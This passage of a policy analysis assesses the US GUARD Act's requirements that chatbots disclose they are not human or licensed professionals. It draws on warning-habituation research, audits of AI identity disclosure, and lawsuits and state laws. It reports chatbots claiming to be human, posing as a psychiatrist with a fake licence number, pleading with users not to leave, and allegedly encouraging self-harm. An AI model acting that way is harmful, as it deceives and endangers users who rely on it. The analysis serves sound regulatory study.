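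Researchers could randomly assign regular users of companion chatbots to a warm or a plainer chatbot, and within each group to recurring notices that the chatbot is not human, neutral suggestions to take a break, or no interruption. They would need to measure both attachment and time spent chatting over several weeks. If the notices and the break suggestions shortened sessions equally, the cause would be the interruption rather than the statement that the chatbot is an AI.

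## Studies of repeated warnings in gambling, computer security and screen time

The introduced text of the GUARD Act would have required chatbots to repeat both notices during a long conversation, and the reported text still requires them to repeat that they are not licensed professionals. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of repetition in a companion app, but researchers have measured how people respond to repeated messages that interrupt them on gambling sites, computers and phones.

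The usual worry is habituation, which *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) defines as a "decreased response to repeated stimulation". People form a mental model of a message when they first see it. When the message appears again, the brain unconsciously compares it with that model and pays less attention if the two match closely. Habituation differs from tiredness, which would also dull the response to new messages. Habituation partly reverses after a break from the message.

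Researchers measure habituation to repeated warnings with brain scans, which detect falling activity in visual areas, and with eye trackers, which count how often a person's gaze settles on the warning. They also count how often people follow its advice. This last measure matters most to a regulator, but people can ignore advice for reasons other than habituation.

### Computer security warnings

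Vance and colleagues scanned 15 adults while showing them 40 security warnings, each four times a day for five days. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others changed between showings, for instance by turning red or jiggling. Participants' gaze settled on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, which was slower for the warnings that changed.

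The researchers then tested behaviour over three weeks. Every weekday, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store that, unknown to them, the researchers had built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had instructions to reject any app that requested certain permissions, such as to delete their photos or sell their browsing data, and they had to pass a quiz on these rules. Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87 percent of the risky apps at the start and 55 percent at the end. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the figure fell only from 87 to 76 percent.

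The students still knew which permissions were risky. In a final survey, they rated their concern about those permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. People can evidently stop acting on a message about a fact they still know and care about. But habituation may not explain the whole decline. The students needed three apps a day to finish their task, and they may have learned that installing a risky one did them no harm.

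They saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday, close to the four non-human notices a day that the bill as introduced would have required for someone who spent two hours with a companion. Attention can fall much faster. The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message dropped from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three showings. Some of that drop is harmless, because people don't need 15 seconds to reread a message they remember.

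These results are better evidence about attention to a notice than about its benefits. A security warning concerns a decision the user is about to make, and in the app experiment it contained new information each time. A notice that a chatbot is not human repeats the same fact and requires no decision, so a user who already knows the fact loses little by ignoring it. Habituation might even limit the distress that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear reminders could cause, since a notice that users no longer take in is less likely to upset them.

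The larger risk may be that users start to ignore other messages. People used to ignoring warnings in one setting may ignore similar ones elsewhere, according to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023). They may also miss a change in a familiar message. Vance and colleagues report that, after a dialog had appeared many times in quick succession, only 14 percent of users immediately noticed that its contents had changed. Someone who uses a companion chatbot and dismisses a box about licensed professionals every hour might therefore dismiss a similar box containing a suicide hotline. Companies could reduce this risk by making crisis messages look different from routine notices. *Your Attention Please*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes tests of ways to draw users' attention to the important text in a security dialog.

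### Pop-ups during gambling

Gambling pop-ups are closer to a recurring chatbot notice because they interrupt something people enjoy and may find hard to stop. In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a website that showed players a message after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour of play. At first the message only told players how many games they had played and asked whether they wanted to continue. The site later added that few people play so long, that the chance of winning does not rise with time, and that a break often helps.

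The researchers compared 800,000 sessions from before the change with 800,000 from after it. Of the 11,232 sessions that reached the original message, 75 (0.7 percent) ended there. With the longer message, 169 of 11,878 (1.4 percent) did. The rate doubled, but more than 98 percent of sessions still continued. The researchers did not randomly assign the messages, so they can't rule out that other differences between the two periods caused the increase. They also can't tell which of the added sentences helped.

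The effect was also unreliable for individual players. The 75 sessions that ended at the original message belonged to 71 people, 59 of whom ignored the same message in at least one other session.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023) reports a stronger test. Two gambling companies randomly assigned 14,153 players to different messages or none. The test ran for eight weeks at one company and about six at the other. A "reality check" appeared after every hour of continuous play and showed the player's recent bets and losses. Players had to dismiss it before they could continue. Other messages included tips on healthy gambling, which one site showed in a rotating banner, and a warning to players whose activity had risen sharply.

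None of the messages significantly reduced the amount people bet. Compared with players who saw no message, those who got the reality check bet 4.5 percent more on casino games and 2.1 percent more on sports, but chance could explain both differences. Casino players assigned to the high-activity warning bet 8.9 percent more, a statistically significant increase.

This experiment resembles the committee's decision to drop the 30-minute interval because both companies had already been showing the reality check to all their players. The group that got no message lost a familiar reminder and did not start betting more. If recurring chatbot notices work the same way, removing them would make little difference to the average user.

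The evidence is weaker for heavy players. Among the quarter of casino players who had bet the most before the experiment, those who got the reality check bet 9.7 percent less than the rest. A rough calculation from the reported p-value suggests the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 25 percent to a rise of about 6 percent, so the hourly message might have helped them considerably or not at all. The authority also could not check whether players noticed the messages, which it had designed to be easy to dismiss.

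Laboratory experiments have found larger effects, especially when the message reminds players of a goal they set themselves. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment in which 59 students played a simulated slot machine. About 90 percent of those who were reminded of their own spending limit kept to it, compared with 43 percent of those who weren't. The students had volunteered, which may have made them more cooperative than players on a real site.

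Making people think about their own behaviour can also backfire. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024) reviewed nine studies of pop-ups and found mixed results. In one, negative and self-evaluative messages were associated with more gambling. In another, a message encouraging players to reflect on their gambling slowed their betting when they were losing, but they placed larger bets.

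Riley and colleagues also describe studies of forced breaks. A 90-second break after an hour of play had no observed effect on 7,190 Norwegian gamblers. A European gambling site imposed a 60-minute break on customers who had deposited money ten times within 24 hours, and the share who stopped gambling for the day rose from 0.1 to 45 percent. In a laboratory study of 141 students, breaks of three and eight minutes increased the craving to gamble, and the longer break increased it more. An interruption too short to let the urge pass may therefore make people want to return. The same could happen with a companion chatbot, although people miss a companion and a card game for different reasons.

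Gambling research also gives little support to a 30-minute interval. Auer and Griffiths cite one study in which a pop-up after 60 minutes worked better than one after 15, 30 or 45, and another in which players were no more likely to stop after 30 minutes than after 60.

These studies are more useful for judging whether an interruption will shorten a chatbot session than for judging the statement that the chatbot is not human. A reality check gives players figures they may not have been tracking, such as their losses in the past hour, while a non-human notice contains no such figures and doesn't suggest a break.

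### Phones, social media and chatbots

Prompts that limit screen time have shown better results, mostly among people who chose to use them. The phone app one sec imposes a brief pause when its user tries to open another app, such as Instagram. According to its maker, a six-week field study of 280 people found that users closed the other app after 36 percent of these pauses. By the end, they were trying to open such apps 37 percent less often than in the first week. These people had installed one sec to use their phones less, and their motivation may have been highest when they started.

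Another app, Wellspent, shows a full-screen message when users reach a time limit they have set for a social media app. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a randomised trial in which Wellspent reduced problematic smartphone use overall and the time people spent on the apps they found most problematic. It did not significantly reduce problematic social media use or make people more confident in their self-control. A notice could similarly cut the hours someone spends with a companion chatbot without weakening their attachment to it.

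Both apps help people keep to a decision they have already made. The GUARD Act's notices would appear whether or not the user wanted to use the chatbot less. A company could add a personal time limit for users who want one, but neither version of the bill requires it.

Some AI companies have added break reminders without a law requiring them. OpenAI announced in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, that ChatGPT would start showing them during long sessions. The example in the announcement includes the question "is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". It mentions how long the user has been chatting but not that ChatGPT is an AI. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, but it did not specify how long a session must last to trigger one or how many people stop when they see it. As of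 December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Character.AI, which also notifies users of time spent, appears to have published data on whether these reminders shorten sessions or reduce attachment.

Chatbot companies could test the reminder's effect fairly cheaply by randomly varying it and recording what users do next, as the Danish gambling companies did. They would have to track users for weeks, because someone who closes the app at the reminder may return ten minutes later.

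A companion chatbot may also undermine the app's break reminders by urging users to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot answered a user's goodbye with messages such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" A slot machine can be designed to hold a player's attention, but it doesn't respond to a player's departure with emotional appeals. If a companion chatbot does this, a law against such replies might help people leave more than a reminder would.

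### What this means for the design of a notice

Earlier studies summarised in *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018) found that users tend to ignore passive signs, such as the padlock in a browser's address bar, and respond more to warnings that interrupt them and require an action. This supports showing a card that users must dismiss at the start of a conversation, particularly on a messaging service where they might mistake a chatbot for a person. Wongbandue's label scrolled off the screen, but a card would at least have stayed until he responded. Repeating the card every half hour has less support, because the Danish reality check also required players to dismiss it and had no clear effect.

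Varying the appearance of a recurring notice should slow habituation, and the GUARD Act allows companies to do this. But a new design only helps people notice a message, so changing the content may be more useful for users who already know what it says. A message such as "You have been talking for two hours" gives users information they may not have realised. One participant in the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues wrote, "sometimes I lose track of time".

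A fixed timer is also an imprecise way to identify the users who most need an interruption. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length does. A user who opens a companion forty times a day for five minutes each time would never reach a 30-minute reminder if each visit counted as a new conversation. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes diaries in which sessions lasted from fifteen minutes to four hours. In some of them the chatbot was open in the background while the person cooked or worked, so a timer that measured elapsed time could go off while nobody was reading.

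The alternative is to show the notice in response to what the user says. Section 5(c) already does this in one case, by prohibiting the chatbot from claiming to be human when a user asks. A company could also show the notice when a user proposes to meet the chatbot or asks for its address. Users who say these things may be mistaken about what the chatbot is, so the notice is more likely to tell them something they need to know. Fewer notices would appear in ordinary conversations, which should also reduce habituation.

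Showing a non-human notice when a user seems distressed would be riskier. Nguyen and colleagues quote a companion user who felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" and seemed to have nobody else to turn to. The user already knew the chatbot was an AI, and this was part of what hurt. A crisis message could at least give the user a way to reach a person.

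## Audits of what chatbots say about themselves, and tests of professional disclaimers

Two of the four duties in section 5(c) concern the chatbot's replies rather than the notices a company displays. A chatbot must not claim to be human when a user asks, and it must not pose as a licensed professional. Researchers can test both by questioning chatbots, so there is better evidence about whether chatbots would comply than about how notices affect users.

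### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

A chatbot's answer depends partly on instructions the user never sees. One company trains the language model, and another may write a system prompt, which is text the model receives before each conversation. Companion apps use system prompts to give a character its name and personality.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has published two audits that varied these instructions. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested text and voice models that were told to be a helpful assistant, to play a human such as a woman called Jane, or never to admit to being an AI. The models often disclosed that they were AIs under the first instruction, much less often when playing a human, and almost never when told not to.

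The second audit, *RealityTest* (2026), used questions written by real people to ask models directly whether they were AIs. The researchers gave 17 text models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, with no instruction about disclosure. The share of answers that plainly said the model was an AI ranged from 8 to 92 percent for the text models and from 10 to 57 percent for six speech models. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and Google's models were among the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13 percent of the time and its later GPT-5.1 did so 86 percent of the time, so a rate measured in spring 2026 may not hold for a model's next version.

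These figures overstate how often the models would have broken the GUARD Act's rule. The researchers counted only a plain admission as disclosure, so a model that changed the subject failed, as did one that claimed to be a man called Marcus. Claiming to be a man clearly violates the bill, but changing the subject does so only if a court considers evasion a way to "otherwise respond deceptively".

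The wording of the question explained 26 percent of the variation among text models, while the choice of model explained 18 percent. This makes compliance hard to guarantee. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to disclose, or adding a separate program that detects questions about identity and corrects the answer. Such a program would have to recognise many phrasings, and the questions people wrote for *RealityTest* were far more varied than those a language model generated.

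Many people also don't ask directly whether they are talking to an AI. The researchers showed 784 participants the end of a conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether their partner was an AI. Only 31 percent of the 3,152 replies were direct questions. Another 18 percent were questions about the partner's life, such as whether it was married, and 11 percent were requests for something a machine might not manage, such as a video call. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because they would offend a real match. A chatbot that says it has been married for ten years has misled the user without being asked whether it is human, and its reply may be lawful on the narrower reading of the bill.

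The bill makes no exception for role play, but a distinction proposed by Gausen and colleagues could help. They would require chatbots to answer "Are you human?" truthfully but let a character answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because software can play a girlfriend but cannot be human. Someone enjoying a story would lose the illusion only if they asked whether the character was human. Some questions are harder to classify. Thongbue Wongbandue asked the chatbot Big sis Billie whether it was real, and a company could argue that a fictional persona is real in some sense.

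The prohibition would probably matter most outside companion apps. *RealityTest* surveyed 503 British adults and found that 63 percent had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. When the researchers added reports from Reddit, only 7 of 356 concerned AI companions or therapy. This fits earlier evidence that most companion users know what they are talking to.

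A company can easily make a chatbot much less likely to disclose that it is an AI. The researchers added one sentence to the system prompts of the three best text models and three best speech models, telling them never to say they were AI, and disclosure fell to between 3 and 27 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90 percent, with no role or instruction, to below 5 percent. The GUARD Act can address such instructions because it applies to the company that offers the chatbot to the public, which usually writes or approves the system prompt. It would do little against scammers, who are already breaking the law.

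### Experts with invented careers

The bill bans chatbots from posing as professionals, whether or not anyone asks. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested a similar situation. Diep gave 16 freely downloadable models one of four human careers or a neutral instruction, then asked four questions about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired their knowledge. None of the questions directly asked whether the model was an AI. An answer counted as disclosure if it mentioned being an AI, described the model's training or denied having human experience.

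Under neutral instructions, the models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8 percent of answers. When assigned a human professional persona, they did so in 36.2 percent. The neurosurgeon persona had the lowest rate, and only 3.8 percent of its answers to the first question included the disclosure. In one conversation, the model described its medical school, six-year residency and thousands of operations. It also acknowledged uncertainty, which a reader could have taken as a sign of an honest doctor.

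The system prompt had told the model that it was a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, so the low rate is unsurprising. The audit is useful because Diep also tried to raise the rate. A general instruction to prioritise honesty barely helped, but "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" almost tripled the neurosurgeon's rate. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered the rate, so a company can't assume that describing the character as fiction will make a model more candid.

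| Audit | Instructions to the model | Answers that disclosed an AI |
|---|---|---|
| *RealityTest*, six best models | No role | 75–91% |
| *RealityTest*, six best models | A role, such as customer service agent | 52–78% |
| *RealityTest*, six best models | A role and an order never to say it is AI | 3–27% |
| Diep, 16 models | Neutral | 99.8–99.9% |
| Diep, 16 models | Human career (average of four) | 36.2% |
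| Diep, 16 models | Neurosurgeon | 22.7% |
| Diep, 16 models | Neurosurgeon, described as role play | 12.4% |
| Diep, 16 models | Neurosurgeon, with permission to be honest | 66.6% |

The two audits used different questions, so their rates are not comparable. Diep's rates also don't measure violations of the GUARD Act, because a chatbot could fail to mention that it is an AI without claiming a licence, or say that it is an AI and then describe a medical career.

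Even with the best instruction, a third of the neurosurgeon persona's answers contained no disclosure. To comply, a company would do better to drop the persona or check replies for claims about licences before users see them. Such claims are easier to detect than evasiveness because they tend to contain a few predictable words and numbers.

### Complaints and lawsuits

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and about two dozen other organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Character.AI and Meta over user-made "therapist" characters that claimed credentials and promised confidentiality. The FTC enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices but does not have to act on such complaints. That September it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they protect children from harm by companion chatbots, but such orders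 only gather information.

The most detailed case is from Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, describes how a state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When the investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired, Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment and said that judging whether medication could help was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

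The state argues that Character.AI is practising medicine without a licence. Levy (2026) reports that the state also accuses the chatbots of deceiving users into thinking a licensed professional is advising them. The state does not need to show that anyone was hurt or fooled, because its medical licensing law lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof of individual injury. The investigator was not fooled, so the case provides no evidence of how many users believed the chatbots, though it is good evidence of what they would say.

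Character.AI says its characters are fictional and meant for role play, and that every chat prominently tells users they are not talking to a real person. According to the law firm Dechert, the company argues that users who have been told an interaction is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. Governor Shapiro's administration asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the conduct while the case continues. The court does not appear to have ruled on that request by early December 2026.

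Spotlight PA (2026), a news organisation, found that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, like those on Character.AI, gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) explains that the reporter picked ten popular chatbots, described symptoms to them and asked for a diagnosis. Where a site had no ready-made doctor, the reporter created one by writing a description. A user who has just created a doctor character is unlikely to mistake it for a real doctor, but a user who finds somebody else's character through a search, as the investigator did, knows less about it.

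Kentucky's suit, dated 8 January 2026, mainly accuses Character.AI and its founders of exposing children to sexual content and self-harm material. It also alleges that characters labelled themselves psychologists, therapists and doctors and gave minors mental health advice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The state added to its allegations in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes a filing alleging that chatbots sometimes advised users to injure, starve or kill themselves. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the documents it reviewed in December.

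Both states may face a different opponent if the company is sold in bankruptcy. It filed on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits but generally lets governments keep enforcing public safety and consumer laws. Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court asking for protections in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions the characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors.

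The company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month. After the sale, an order against the old company might achieve little unless the states can also enforce it against the new owner.

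### Supportive talk mistaken for therapy

A chatbot can give the impression of treating someone without claiming to be a therapist. Ethicists use the term "therapeutic misconception" when patients in medical trials believe that research procedures are meant to treat them. Writers on chatbots have borrowed the term for users' belief that a supportive chatbot is giving them therapy. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) explain in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that simulated empathy and constant validation can lead users to overestimate what a chatbot can do for them. Marketing words such as "compassionate" may have the same effect.

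It is plausible that some users mistake chatbots for therapists, but there is little evidence of how common this misconception is. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles and found it discussed in two, both conceptual papers without data. Many people could form it, since the surveys they cite found that between 24 and 48.7 percent of users had turned to language models for mental health support. But using a chatbot for support does not imply mistaking it for a therapist.

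The misconception could do the most harm in an emergency. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) warns that people with mental illness may not understand that a chatbot cannot provide care during a crisis, and that a chatbot may delay referral to a person while someone's depression or suicidal thinking gets worse. When Juliana Peralta told Hero that she intended to end her life, the app alerted nobody, whereas a therapist would have had a professional duty to act.

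The GUARD Act deals with these two problems separately. Its ban on posing as a professional would apply to Emilie's licence number, but not to a companion chatbot that never mentions a qualification and gradually becomes a user's substitute for treatment through nightly conversations. Only the non-professional notice covers that case.

### Disclaimers and reliance

Companies once relied on their models to warn users, and medical answers from early chatbots often included a statement that the chatbot was not a doctor. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou tested models released between 2022 and 2025 with 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and searched the answers for such disclaimers. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025 for the images.

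That study counted disclaimers in the answers, so it would have missed a permanent line under the text box. It also does not show whether the decline in disclaimers left users worse off. If people had stopped reading the old disclaimers, they lost little when the models stopped producing them. But because of the decline, the GUARD Act's notice would rarely duplicate a warning in the answer itself.

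In the most relevant experiment, a 2024 study that Diep cites, Luise Metzger and colleagues told some of their nearly 600 participants beforehand that a conversational agent might give inaccurate information. The warning did not reduce trust. An authoritative writing style increased it, and people who trusted the agent more were also more persuaded by it. These results support the ban on false credentials more than the notice, since claiming a medical licence is an obvious way to sound authoritative, but the experiment did not test claims about credentials.

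Warnings attached to a particular answer have worked better. Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the search engine less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. An impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. The GUARD Act's notice would be the same whether an answer was correct or dangerous, so it would not give readers the information about a particular answer that the successful phrase did.

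There is less evidence on the other kinds of advice the notice must cover. Diep cites a study of financial decisions in which people who saw an AI adviser as more human-like also trusted it more, and those who trusted it because it seemed competent saw less risk. The study found only associations and did not involve a disclaimer. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether the GUARD Act's notice, or a similar one, changes how people use legal, financial or psychological advice from a chatbot.

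A disclaimer could increase users' trust in a chatbot. Monteith and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may trust and engage with a chatbot more after it admits its shortcomings. A company's banner may not have this effect, because users might not take it as the chatbot's own admission. The risk of increasing trust seems greater if the chatbot writes the notice in the voice of a caring character.

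### What "does not provide" would tell a user

A lawyer would read "services" in the non-professional notice as the work of a licensed practitioner, and in that sense the notice is true of almost any chatbot. But someone who has just received a detailed explanation of a blood test may well see the notice as boilerplate that the product contradicts. The contradiction would be sharper with a character like Emilie, which offered to assess a patient for medication, because the user would see a fixed sentence denying that the chatbot provides medical services above a personal reply offering such a service.

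The sentence also leaves out the facts that a person with a therapeutic misconception needs: nobody is monitoring the conversation, the chatbot cannot examine anyone, and it may be unable to summon help. A company could add a line such as "No one will be alerted if you are in danger", if that is true of its product. The line would give a user like Juliana specific information and a reason to contact a person. The company could test whether it would also frighten people away from confiding at all.

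The instruction to consult a licensed professional is the more useful half of the notice. It takes a few seconds to read and could save the life of someone with chest pain or suicidal thoughts. Professionals can examine a patient, answer to a licensing board and owe duties to the people they advise. Athni (2026) describes a debate over whether systems without those duties or that accountability should be allowed to fill the same role. Some legislators have decided they should not, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the states that go further than a notice.

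Other users may be unable to afford a lawyer, or may be rehearsing a question they are ashamed to ask a doctor. Monteith and colleagues note that in health screening, some people reveal more to a computer than to a human. If the notice persuades these users that they shouldn't be asking, they may get no advice instead of better advice. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen.

Research on security warnings suggests that regular users would soon stop reading the notice, so it is unlikely to deter many of them. New and anxious users would be the most likely to read it closely, so its drawbacks might fall mostly on them. People who have relied on the same companion for months would notice it least, though the repetition seems intended for them. Showing the notice when a user asks for a diagnosis or describes a crisis would reach both groups when it is relevant. The bill would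 still require the routine notices.

Character.AI already cites its disclaimers in its legal defence, and a required notice would give every chatbot company a similar argument, in words chosen by Congress. A New York bill, S7263A, would prevent companies from escaping liability by telling users that they are dealing with a non-human chatbot, Dechert reports. The state's Senate passed the bill on 26 May 2026 and sent it to the Assembly.

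The ban on false claims also has drawbacks, mostly for fiction. A character who plays a surgeon in a hospital drama might violate it, although no reader of the story needs protection. But the ban does not depend on users noticing, remembering or acting on anything, so its effect cannot wear off with repetition. Regulators can also enforce it without settling any question of psychology. Pennsylvania's investigator needed only a free account, one conversation and a register of licence numbers. To find out whether the recurring notice leads anyone to see a doctor, researchers would have to track users who see it and users who don't.

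## Experience under laws that already require notices

Differences between state laws may create those two groups without an experiment. New York has required companion chatbots to tell users they are not human since 5 November 2025. California has had a narrower rule since 1 January 2026, and rules in five more states will take effect on 1 January 2027. The effects of these laws on users are much harder to establish than the differences in what they require.

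### Who must be told, and how often

New York's one-sentence rule, New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), requires a company to tell the user, in speech or writing, that the user is not communicating with a human. The company must give this notice at the start of an AI companion interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The starting notice is not required more than once a day. Higley's interview attributes to New York a reminder that the companion cannot feel human emotion, but section 1702 does not require those words, so New York's experience won't show whether they make a difference.

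California's SB 243 (*Companion chatbots*, 2025) sets stricter notice rules for minors than for adults. A company must tell adults that its companion chatbot is not human only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was. It must always notify users it knows are minors, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) follows California's model, but its rules for minors also apply when the company merely has reason to believe that a user is under 18. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) goes further by requiring a notice to all users of companion chatbots at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors. Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026) reports the same intervals.

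The table shows how many notices each rule would require in one unbroken four-hour session, if the company uses timed messages.

| Rule | Who must be told | When | Notices in four hours | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All AI companion users | Start (at most once a day), then every 3 hours | 2 | 5 November 2025 |
| California, adults | Companion users, if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | Not specified | 0 or 1 | 1 January 2026 |
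| California, minors | Companion users known to be minors | Once, then every 3 hours | 2 | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People to whom it is not obvious | By the first interaction | 0 or 1 | 2 August 2026 |
| Oregon, adults | Companion users, if a reasonable person would think it was human | Not specified | 0 or 1 | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon, minors | Companion users known or thought to be minors | Once, then every 3 hours | 2 | 1 January 2027 |
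| Washington, adults | All companion users | Start, then every 3 hours | 2 | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington, minors | Known minors, and users of companions directed to minors | Start, then every hour | 4 | 1 January 2027 |
| GUARD Act, introduced text | Users of all public chatbots | Start, then every 30 minutes | 8 | Not law |
| GUARD Act, reported text | Users of all public chatbots | Start | 1 | Not law |

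The introduced text required a notice every 30 minutes, while state laws usually require one every three hours. The reported text requires fewer notices than New York's law in a long session but more for someone who has many short ones. Someone who had ten five-minute conversations in a day would get ten notices under the reported text and one under New York's law.

New York's second notice appears three hours into a session, which is a long time even for a committed user. Character.AI users reportedly average two hours a day, and someone who spent all of it in one session would never see the second notice. Any evidence from New York will therefore be mostly about the opening notice.

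Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, compare twelve state laws, including the four above. Their account of the other eight gives these intervals.

| State | Repeated notice for adults | Repeated notice for minors | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours, or a permanent label | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | Every 3 hours | Every hour, or a permanent label | 1 January 2027 |
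| Georgia | Every 3 hours | Every hour | 1 July 2027 |
| Hawaii | None | Every hour, or a permanent label | On signing, in 2026 |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | None | Every 3 hours, or a permanent label | 1 July 2027 |
| Rhode Island | Every 3 hours | Same as adults | 1 January 2027 |

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) disagrees on two states. It lists Iowa among the states that require chatbots to remind all users every three hours, and it does not mention an hourly rule for minors in Georgia. A company building a chatbot would have to check both points in the statutes.

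Six states let companies replace the timed reminders for minors with a label that stays on the screen. That option matters more than whether the reminders appear every hour or every three hours. A permanent label would not scroll out of view, as the one in Wongbandue's chat did, but it doesn't interrupt users and, like the padlock icon in a browser, is easy to ignore.

The states also define a companion differently. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover general conversational services, so their rules apply to ordinary assistants. New York, Georgia, Hawaii, Oregon and Rhode Island cover only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship. Eichen and Leong think that the definition's requirement that the chatbot ask emotional questions without being prompted will exclude many products. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology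 companies are trying to write state safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

### Europe and China

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with an AI. Companies must give this notice no later than the first interaction, but the article does not require them to repeat it. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

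The article makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are dealing with a chatbot. The UK label experiment suggests that most people recognise a chatbot without being told. A company that sells an app as an AI companion can therefore fairly argue that it owes its users no notice. That argument is much weaker for a persona on a messaging service. The exception removes the notice for the people who would learn least from it, whereas the GUARD Act requires one for everyone.

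China's internet regulator took a different approach in draft rules on human-like AI services, which it published in December 2025. After two hours of continuous use, users would be reminded to pause. They would also be reminded that the content is AI-generated when they first log in, when they log in again, and when the company detects signs of excessive dependence. Because that last reminder depends on behaviour rather than time spent, it could reach people who visit often but briefly. It would also reach the users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think it is most likely to hurt.

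### Laws on therapy and professional titles

The GUARD Act's non-professional notice has much less precedent than its non-human notice. States have mostly banned false claims instead of requiring a disclaimer. According to Eichen and Leong, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska prohibit companies from letting a chatbot claim to provide professional mental health care. Colorado also bans presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a lawyer's or dietitian's, and Connecticut has a similar ban that protects only minors. Their comparison lists no state that requires companion chatbots to repeat during a conversation that they provide no professional services.

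The Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, an earlier draft of the state's chatbot bill, included a recurring notice similar to the one the GUARD Act would require about licensed professionals. It would have told users at the start, every three hours and in every new session that the chatbot should not be used for mental or physical medical advice. The engrossed bill does not contain this notice.

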